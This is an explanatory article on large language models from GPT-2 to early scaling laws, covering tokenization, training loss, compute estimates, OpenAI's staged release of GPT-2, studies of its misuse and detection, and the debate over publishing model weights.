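# Large language models after GPT-3: scale, capability forecasts, misuse and access

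## How language models work and how their size is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Between 2019 and 2022, the leading models grew from about 1.5 billion to several hundred billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's predictions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters from the San Francisco company OpenAI. The paper's publication in May 2020 set off arguments about what larger models would be able to do, how people would misuse them, and who should be allowed to use or copy them.

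### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Given "She filled the kettle to make", it might assign 25 per cent to "some", 20 per cent to "a" and 15 per cent to "tea", and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other continuations (the figures are invented). To write text, software picks one continuation according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer sentence. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, gives the training objective as "predict the next word, given all of the previous words".

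Scoring one step at a time is enough to score a whole text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each taken given the pieces before it:

p(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

In the 2019 GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues argue from this formula that a good enough predictor of text should be able to answer questions without anything added for that purpose. When a document is followed by a question about it, the most likely continuation is the answer. Translations and summaries are also text, so a model could produce them the same way.

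Language models process text as tokens, which are often shorter than words. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues used byte-pair encoding to build the vocabulary of tokens. The method starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, which was 50,257 for GPT-2. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The basic method wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the team barred merges between letters and punctuation. Because the procedure starts from bytes, the model can assign a probability to any string in any script. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) ran the same tokenizer on 16.2 billion words of web text and got 22.9 billion tokens, or about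 1.4 per word. At that rate, the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 equal about 210 billion words.

Training needs a single number for how poor the predictions are. That number is the cross-entropy loss. For each token of a real text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, takes the natural logarithm, flips the sign, and averages over all n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

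Suppose the sentence about the kettle continues with "some tea". The model gave "some" a probability of 0.25 and then, given "some", gave "tea" a probability of 0.5. The penalties are −ln 0.25 = 1.386 and −ln 0.5 = 0.693, and the loss over the two tokens is their average, 1.04. If the model had given "tea" a probability of only 0.01, the second penalty would have been 4.605 and the loss 3.00, so a confident mistake raises the loss sharply. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would score ln 50,257, or 10.8. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexity in the first example is 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Losses are comparable only when models are tested on the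 same text, split into the same tokens, because a different vocabulary changes what counts as one prediction.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss. For each batch of text, the training program computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, so the program made more than 90,000 such adjustments. A model learns grammar and facts because they help lower the loss, and nobody writes them into the parameters by hand. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth power law as models grow.

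### The transformer and its parameters

The GPT models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position gather information from others. The model computes a "query" for the position and a "key" and a "value" for every position it may look at. It compares the query with the keys, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. A small network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process. When the model predicts the word after "some", attention lets it draw directly on an earlier word such as "kettle",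 even one 300 tokens back.

Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time. Each step depends on the result of the last, so a thousand tokens take a thousand consecutive steps, however many processors are available. During training, a transformer can process all positions at once because the full text is already available, and a mask hides later tokens from each prediction. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which do many operations in parallel. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes a drawback: the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, since every position has to be compared with every other. Even so, the larger translation model of Vaswani and colleagues trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs, and it beat the best earlier combination of systems at English-to-German translation with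 less than a third of the computation.

Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are in the matrices used for attention and for the small network in each layer. If the vectors have length d, a standard layer has four d × d matrices for attention and two d × 4d matrices for the small network, for a total of 12d² parameters. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimate a model's size as N ≈ 12 × layers × d². GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of length 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion parameters. The tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors add about 0.6 billion, bringing the total to about 174.6 billion, which is usually rounded to 175 billion.

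| Model | Published | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | Over 7,000 unpublished books |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages (40 GB) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia |

The smallest version of GPT-2 is also listed in some sources as having 117 million parameters, which is incorrect. OpenAI later acknowledged in a note to its published code that its original counts contained an error. The formula above gives about 124 million when GPT-2's larger vocabulary is included. The difference is unimportant, but both figures appear in the literature for the same model.

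### Pretraining and fine-tuning

GPT-1 shows how the field used language models before size became the main focus. Raw text is abundant, but text that people have labelled for a particular task is scarce and expensive. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues therefore trained a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in a collection of books. In fine-tuning, they trained the same parameters further on labelled examples of one task.

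One of those tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers joined the two sentences with a separator, ran them through the pretrained model, and added a small output layer that turned the final vector into one of the three answers. Three passes through the labelled data were enough for most tasks. The method gave the best results then known on 9 of 12 datasets. It did worse than an older system on RTE, a set of only 2,490 such sentence pairs, scoring 56 per cent against 61.7.

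Four months later, Google's BERT improved on GPT-1's results. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) changed the pretraining task. They selected 15 per cent of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. For comparison, they made one version the same size as GPT-1, with 110 million parameters. It averaged 79.6 on a standard collection of language tasks, against GPT-1's 75.1, but it had also trained on about four times as much text (3.3 billion words), so context from both sides may not explain the whole improvement. A larger version, with 340 million parameters, averaged 82.1 and reached 70.1 per cent on the small dataset where GPT-1 had done poorly. Context from both sides helps a model judge a finished text but is of little use for generating one, because the later words do not exist yet. The GPT models continued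 to predict text from left to right.

With either model, a user who wanted ten tasks done needed ten labelled datasets and ended up with ten altered copies of the model. Making the copies took little computing. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone starting from their pretrained model could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's own AI processor. Getting the labelled data was harder. Brown and colleagues wrote that a task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and asked how anyone would collect that many for a task like critiquing short stories. They also warned that a large model fine-tuned on narrow data can learn accidental patterns in it and score well on the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) without being much good at the underlying task. They observed that people can usually do a new task after an instruction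 or a couple of examples. GPT-3 was their attempt to get a model to do the same through in-context learning, in which the examples are part of the input and the model's parameters don't change.

### Counting the computation

The number of parameters measures a model's size but not the computation used to train it. Researchers measure that computation by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications performed during training, and they can derive the total in a few steps.

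Consider one parameter w in one of the matrices. When a token passes through, the model multiplies w by some input x and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations. Training then works backwards from the loss, and at this point it already has a number g, which measures how the loss would change if that sum changed. It needs two further things from g. One is how the loss depends on x, so that it can carry the calculation back to the layer before; this takes the product g × w and an addition. The other is how the loss depends on w itself, so that it can adjust w; this takes g × x and another addition. The forward pass therefore costs two operations and the backward pass four. For N parameters and D tokens:

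C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) splits the total in the same way, but counts the last two operations only for the parameters being trained, since frozen parameters need no adjustment. Using a finished model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token, or 350 billion for GPT-3.

For GPT-3's training, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Training computation is usually measured in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Brown and colleagues used the unrounded parameter count and got 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaFLOP-days, which is about ten years of work for a machine running at that speed. Training the larger translation transformer of 2017 took about 1/14,000 as many operations.

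The rule ignores the computation that attention uses to compare positions. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this adds between one and two per cent for GPT-3, but it adds a larger share in small models with long inputs. The rule also assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts only the sub-networks in use. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered web crawl.

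Two models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of compute to train. RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, processed 2 trillion tokens and took 49 petaFLOP-days. A smaller version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters processed 300 billion tokens and took 55 petaFLOP-days. The compute total does not determine whether a developer with a given budget should use more parameters or more text, and researchers gave different answers in 2020 and 2022.

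GPT-3's training used little computation by later standards. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train AI models has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in its data with an estimated total above 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times GPT-3's.

### Holding the weights

Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's file would take up about 350 gigabytes. No single GPU in 2020 had that much memory, so running the model took a cluster of them, though a copy would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

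Anyone who has the weights file can run the model without the developer's knowledge, study its internals, share it, and fine-tune it for purposes the developer never considered or would have refused. By the compute rule, fine-tuning all of GPT-3 on 10 million tokens would take one thirty-thousandth of the computation used to pretrain it. After publishing a model's weights, as Google did with BERT in 2018, a developer cannot recall the copies.

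Instead of releasing a model's weights, a developer can keep them on its own computers and offer access through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text over the internet and receives the model's output. The developer can then charge for each token, record what customers ask, filter requests, close an account, or replace the model at any time. It may also offer fine-tuning, but it keeps the altered copy on its own machines and sets the rules for its use. Customers who only want text may find the two arrangements much the same. A researcher who wants to look inside the model, or to repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the model, needs the weights.

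## 2019: GPT-2 and the first staged release

Until 2019, AI researchers usually published a language model's weights along with its paper, as OpenAI had done with GPT-1. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it released only the smallest of the four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It released the other three one by one over the next nine months, while its staff and several outside groups looked for signs of harm.

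### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of GPT-1. OpenAI gathered its training text from web pages linked on the forum Reddit, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. This was an easy way to select pages that people had found worth reading.

GPT-1 had needed fine-tuning for each task, but OpenAI tested GPT-2 zero-shot, meaning without special training for the tasks. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. GPT-2 got 63.2 per cent right, compared with a previous record of 59.2 per cent and more than 95 per cent for people. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 per cent, compared with a previous record of 63.7 per cent and 92 per cent or more for people.

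For other tasks, Radford and colleagues looked for an input whose natural continuation was the answer. They put "TL;DR:" after an article to get a summary. For translation, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and left the last one unfinished. The results were poor. English-to-French translation scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which is slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. But they had filtered non-English pages out of the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI expected such scores to rise with more data and computation, and tested this with GPT-3 a year later.

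GPT-2's long passages of text drew more attention than its benchmark scores. Given an opening sentence or two, it could write a page that stayed on its subject. OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries. OpenAI estimated that about half of attempts gave reasonable text on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model often did badly on technical subjects. It also repeated itself, changed topic without warning, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

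### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI said it was "not releasing the trained model" of GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It published a paper, the smallest version of the model and code for generating text, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

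The phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember as OpenAI's description of GPT-2, came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an appeal in an online magazine, already put the phrase in quotation marks when describing the media coverage. In November The Verge ran a headline about "the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share". OpenAI's own wording was more tentative. It called its decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It argued that AI researchers would eventually have to settle how to publish risky work, as people in biotechnology and computer security were already trying to do, and it offered GPT-2 as a case to learn from.

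Staff gave a similar account in private. For his doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron. Cameron had generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport, and the samples had worried colleagues. But Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default before the stakes rose. Rivalry with Google also played a part. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed generating realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar design, and Cameron's team wanted to frame the subject first.

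In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model. The term meant publishing a family of models gradually so that people could assess each size before the next one came out.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Research paper and sampling code |
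| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts list the two middle models at 345 million and 762 million parameters because of the same counting error that put the smallest at 117 million.

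OpenAI also formed partnerships with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, and gave them access to unreleased versions. The standard contract barred commercial use and required a progress report every four weeks. Partners had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

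### The search for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) contains most of the evidence from those nine months. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own decision.

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with few skills, who might be motivated by curiosity or ideology. The middle tier was competent programmers who could build something like a spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those sponsored by states. OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation and organised hate movements. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage of the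 announcement and its warning. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little understanding of machine learning, and the staff found no sign that any of them had written code. By November the staff had also seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but again found no sign that anyone had built anything.

The forum monitoring is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about intelligence services, which do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues thought the top tier of actors was the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and acknowledged that they could hardly observe it. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2. The evidence is further limited because the 774-million-parameter version had been public for only about 11 weeks when OpenAI published the largest one,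 which only a small circle of people could have misused before then. OpenAI nevertheless relied on the same kind of monitoring when it assessed GPT-3 in 2020.

In the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe text written by GPT-2. They gave the three larger versions the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the selected texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to real New York Times articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported a wider gap for one group of readers, 72 per cent for GPT-2 and 83 per cent for the newspaper. Both results are for texts a person had selected, so they measure what a propagandist could achieve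 by picking the best of GPT-2's output.

Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no person had edited. They used 300 from each version of GPT-2, all continuing the same sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out advertisements and similar debris. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The combined scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Many readers could not follow the story's logic, and one complained of a plot in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written the story.

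OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small gap between the scores of 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to publish the last model. The gap supports the conclusion that the last model added little risk once the 774-million version was public, but it does not show that publishing the 774-million version was safe. The scores also cannot be compared with scores for real journalism, because every participant read a generated story.

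At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected manifestos, speeches and books from four movements (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist), fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, and prompted every copy with the same half-sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that grouped the outputs by topic separated the ideologies fairly well. But the white supremacist copy also produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had set out such arguments in order to rebut them. The study showed that the method was feasible and needed little material, but it did not test whether the propaganda would persuade or recruit anyone.

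### Detecting the text

Software might recognise generated text that readers could not. OpenAI published a detector in May that used only the words and pairs of words in a passage. It correctly classified 88 per cent of passages in a test with the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent with the largest, where guessing would score 50 per cent. For the November release, the team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to distinguish GPT-2's output from real web pages. It was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest model.

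That accuracy depended on the method used to pick tokens from the model's probabilities. Plain sampling picks each token according to those probabilities. Top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely tokens, 40 in these tests. Nucleus sampling picks from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. When Solaiman and colleagues trained the RoBERTa detector on top-40 text from the largest GPT-2, it scored 99.1 per cent on more text of that kind, 73.3 per cent on nucleus samples and 50.2 per cent, about chance, on plain samples. Training on nucleus samples mostly fixed this, with scores between 94.4 and 96.4 per cent on all three kinds.

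An attacker can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left an earlier detector unchanged, the detector's accuracy fell to 76 per cent. Detection is also less accurate on short text. The main tests used passages of 510 tokens, and accuracy passed 90 per cent only at around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

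Even a detector that is 95 per cent accurate will produce mostly false flags if few of the posts it checks are generated. Suppose a website receives a million posts, a model wrote one per cent of them, and the detector errs on 5 per cent of posts of either kind. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 generated posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so about five flags in six will be false. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. It advised platforms to combine detectors with human judgment and with metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

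Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that better detection was a reason to publish text generators. They trained Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, on news articles so that it could write an article to match a given headline and web address. People rated propaganda that Grover had rewritten as more trustworthy than the human originals. The largest Grover also recognised text from Grover models with 92 per cent accuracy, better than models like BERT. The team concluded that "release of generators is critical", since defenders without one would have little recourse.

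OpenAI's experiments undercut part of this argument. RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a detector of the same capacity made from GPT-2 itself. Training a detector also requires only samples of generated text, which OpenAI had published in May without the weights. The Grover team's case is stronger against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, because defenders then need the weights to produce similar samples.

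### Objections and replies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that academic language researchers had reacted mostly badly. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get into the news. Howard took the danger more seriously, warning of software that could fill Twitter and email with plausible prose and drown out everyone else. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's conduct the "opposite of open". In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had helped to build Grover, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

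The charge of publicity-seeking had some basis, since OpenAI had let selected journalists try the model it was withholding from researchers. Jack Clark, its policy director, replied that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and that someone had to create them. That is a fair answer, though a precedent works only if people notice it. Shevlane adds that any laboratory would have struggled to avoid the accusation. Researchers compete for credit, and calling a model dangerously new also implies a breakthrough. One critic mocked the claim of danger by citing GPT-2's improvement of 0.8 on the record perplexity for a set of Wikipedia articles.

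Critics also complained that without the weights, other researchers could not check OpenAI's results or study the risks. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that this was the biggest danger, because defenders would be unprepared when someone hostile built a better generator. OpenAI offered published samples and worked with four partners, but this left out most of the field. The Gradient's appeal similarly argued that Photoshop had not wrecked society because everyone knew photographs could be faked.

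Critics also said the delay was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that others could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would initially reduce the number of organisations able to publish one and give everyone else time to discuss what to do.

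### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Any of them could have made OpenAI's delay ineffective by releasing its own copy.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the work and used about $43,000 worth of free computing time from Google. Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers talked to him for an hour but did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of very advanced AI, then made a different argument. He thought publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that laboratories needed to get into the habit of respecting one another's caution before they built something more dangerous.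 Leahy decided not to publish. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he stood by most of his original arguments but explained that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule. He gave up little by withholding his copy, which had turned out weaker than even the smallest GPT-2.

Two graduate students at Brown University made the opposite choice. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (*OpenGPT-2*) published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million version. They wanted to let others build on it and to show that a malicious group could also copy the model. On standard tests, their copy was generally slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than the second largest. The project used $500,000 worth of free Google computing, though Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient person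 could have managed with less than $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to help, because it was competing with Nvidia to sell AI processors, and for a time its chips were the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff asked only that the students publish quietly.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style, including that of a conspiracy forum. The Grover team then released its largest version, saying that similar models were already available. But two other companies, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, kept their largest models private until OpenAI published its own, and Nvidia released the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model without the weights. Shevlane thinks companies found restraint easier than universities did because managers and public relations staff can stop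 a release, whereas no one has that authority over students at different institutions. He calls OpenAI's staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

### When publishing helps the attacker

Both sides drew on computer security in their arguments. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before the public. The Brown students objected that such delays often last only about a month. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the comparison is misleading for both sides.

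They ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain most if they can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. They gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain only if a remedy exists, someone works on it, and it can spread at a reasonable cost. Publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders, because attackers often find the flaws independently, programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Publishing blueprints for a uranium centrifuge strongly favours attackers, because the blueprints help a country build bombs but don't help other countries defend against them.

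Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is more like the centrifuge than the software flaw, because AI tends to exploit ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no update can change. Readers' trust in fluent prose is similarly hard to remove. Detectors are of limited help because attackers can use them to filter their own output. When the Grover team removed the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. The most likely defenders are also large companies such as Facebook, which could have made the discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant share of cases, publication will aid misuse more than it helps prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of open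 science, which may outweigh the harm.

They also reject the argument that a release does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, since every group would publish if they all reasoned that way. They propose that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, which is close to the argument that persuaded Leahy.

By their method, the delay in releasing GPT-2's weights would have mattered most to competent programmers who lacked the $25,000 to $50,000 for computing to train their own model. A state could train one from the paper, and a teenager on a forum could do little with the weights. OpenAI's monitoring found few signs that competent programmers with little money were interested.

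### What nine months of watching could show

When OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, since getting a usable page took several attempts and a person to choose the best one. Alternatively, the delay may have prevented misuse by keeping the model from people with harmful aims while platforms and readers grew warier. Nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

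The period after November 2019 is somewhat more informative, because the delay no longer kept the weights from anyone. Widespread misuse of GPT-2 still did not follow. Better defences probably don't explain this, since detectors had not reached the accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary. The model's weakness is a more plausible explanation, though the record would look the same if an operation had gone unexposed.

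Clark came to a similar view. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) describes an essay in which Clark compared the decision to a problem traders face, where they can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

The dispute revived in 2026, when Anthropic, which Clark had co-founded, withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw a repeat of the GPT-2 publicity routine and pointed out that Anthropic had since put such a model on sale with some safeguards added. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, dates that release to June. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts OpenAI's evidence, which was samples of passable prose,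 with Anthropic's, which was thousands of serious flaws in real software, one of them 27 years old. The cases also differ, on Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, because software makers can patch flaws while a model stays private, whereas in 2019 nobody had a comparable repair to make.

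## January 2020: The first scaling laws for language models

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, some of its researchers were measuring how much further language models would improve with size. Of GPT-2's four versions, the larger ones predicted text better, but four models were too few to show whether the improvement would continue at a hundred times the size. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published formulas that predict a language model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of its training text, or the computation used to train it.

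Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found the general pattern two years earlier. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the training data, using about 50 years of GPU time. In every field, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. For models that predict words, doubling the text lowered the loss by about 4 per cent. Better model designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data increased. Existing theory predicted much faster improvement, and the team could not explain the difference. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* fitted error to data and model size together. Kaplan and colleagues did the same for transformers, over a much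 wider range than Baidu's, and added computation as a third variable.

### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data. The smallest model, a single layer with vectors of length 8, had 768 parameters. The largest had 1.5 billion, like GPT-2. These counts leave out the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors, because including them made the trend less clear. The amount of training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

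In most runs the team kept everything else the same, with inputs of 1,024 tokens, batches of about 524,000 tokens, and 250,000 parameter updates. That comes to 131 billion tokens, so a model with access to the full dataset went through it almost six times. The team then measured the loss on text kept out of training.

### Three power laws

To measure the effect of one factor, the researchers made sure that the others were not holding the model back. They found three formulas:

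| What limits the model | Predicted loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss × 0.84 |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss × 0.80 |
| Computation (C), in petaFLOP-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss × 0.89 |

The formula for parameters applies to models trained on ample text until they have almost stopped improving. The formula for tokens applies to large models trained until their loss on unseen text stops falling. The formula for computation assumes the developer has chosen the best model size for the available computation.

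All three are power laws, in which the loss depends on a quantity raised to a fixed exponent. Taking logarithms of the first gives

ln L = 0.076 × ln(8.8 × 10¹³) − 0.076 × ln N

This is the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.076 when ln L is plotted against ln N. Each doubling of the number of parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by the same factor as the previous doubling. A researcher can measure small models, draw the line and extend it to estimate the loss of a model that nobody has built.

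Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Using ten times the computation multiplies it by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. The loss keeps falling as computation increases, but by the same formula, halving it takes about a million times as much computation.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Since 117^−0.076 is 0.70, the first formula predicts that the loss will fall by 30 per cent, from 2.30 to 1.60, which halves the perplexity from about 10 to about 5.

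This prediction holds only if the larger model has enough text. With too little, a model overfits, meaning that it learns details of its training data that do not help with new text. Kaplan and colleagues captured this in a joint formula, with slightly different constants:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

With the 22 billion tokens of WebText2 left for training, the formula predicts a loss of 2.31 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 2.01 for one the size of GPT-3, a reduction of only 13 per cent. With the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 was trained on, the larger model's predicted loss falls to 1.66. The team recommended increasing the data about fivefold for every eightfold increase in model size.

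The exact constants depend on the tokenizer and the test text, but the trend also held for other kinds of text. When the researchers tested the same models on books and Wikipedia, the loss fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, a collection of web pages.

### How to spend a computing budget

Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model only by using less text. Researchers usually chose a model size and trained until the loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues found that this wasted computation, because larger models learn more from each token.

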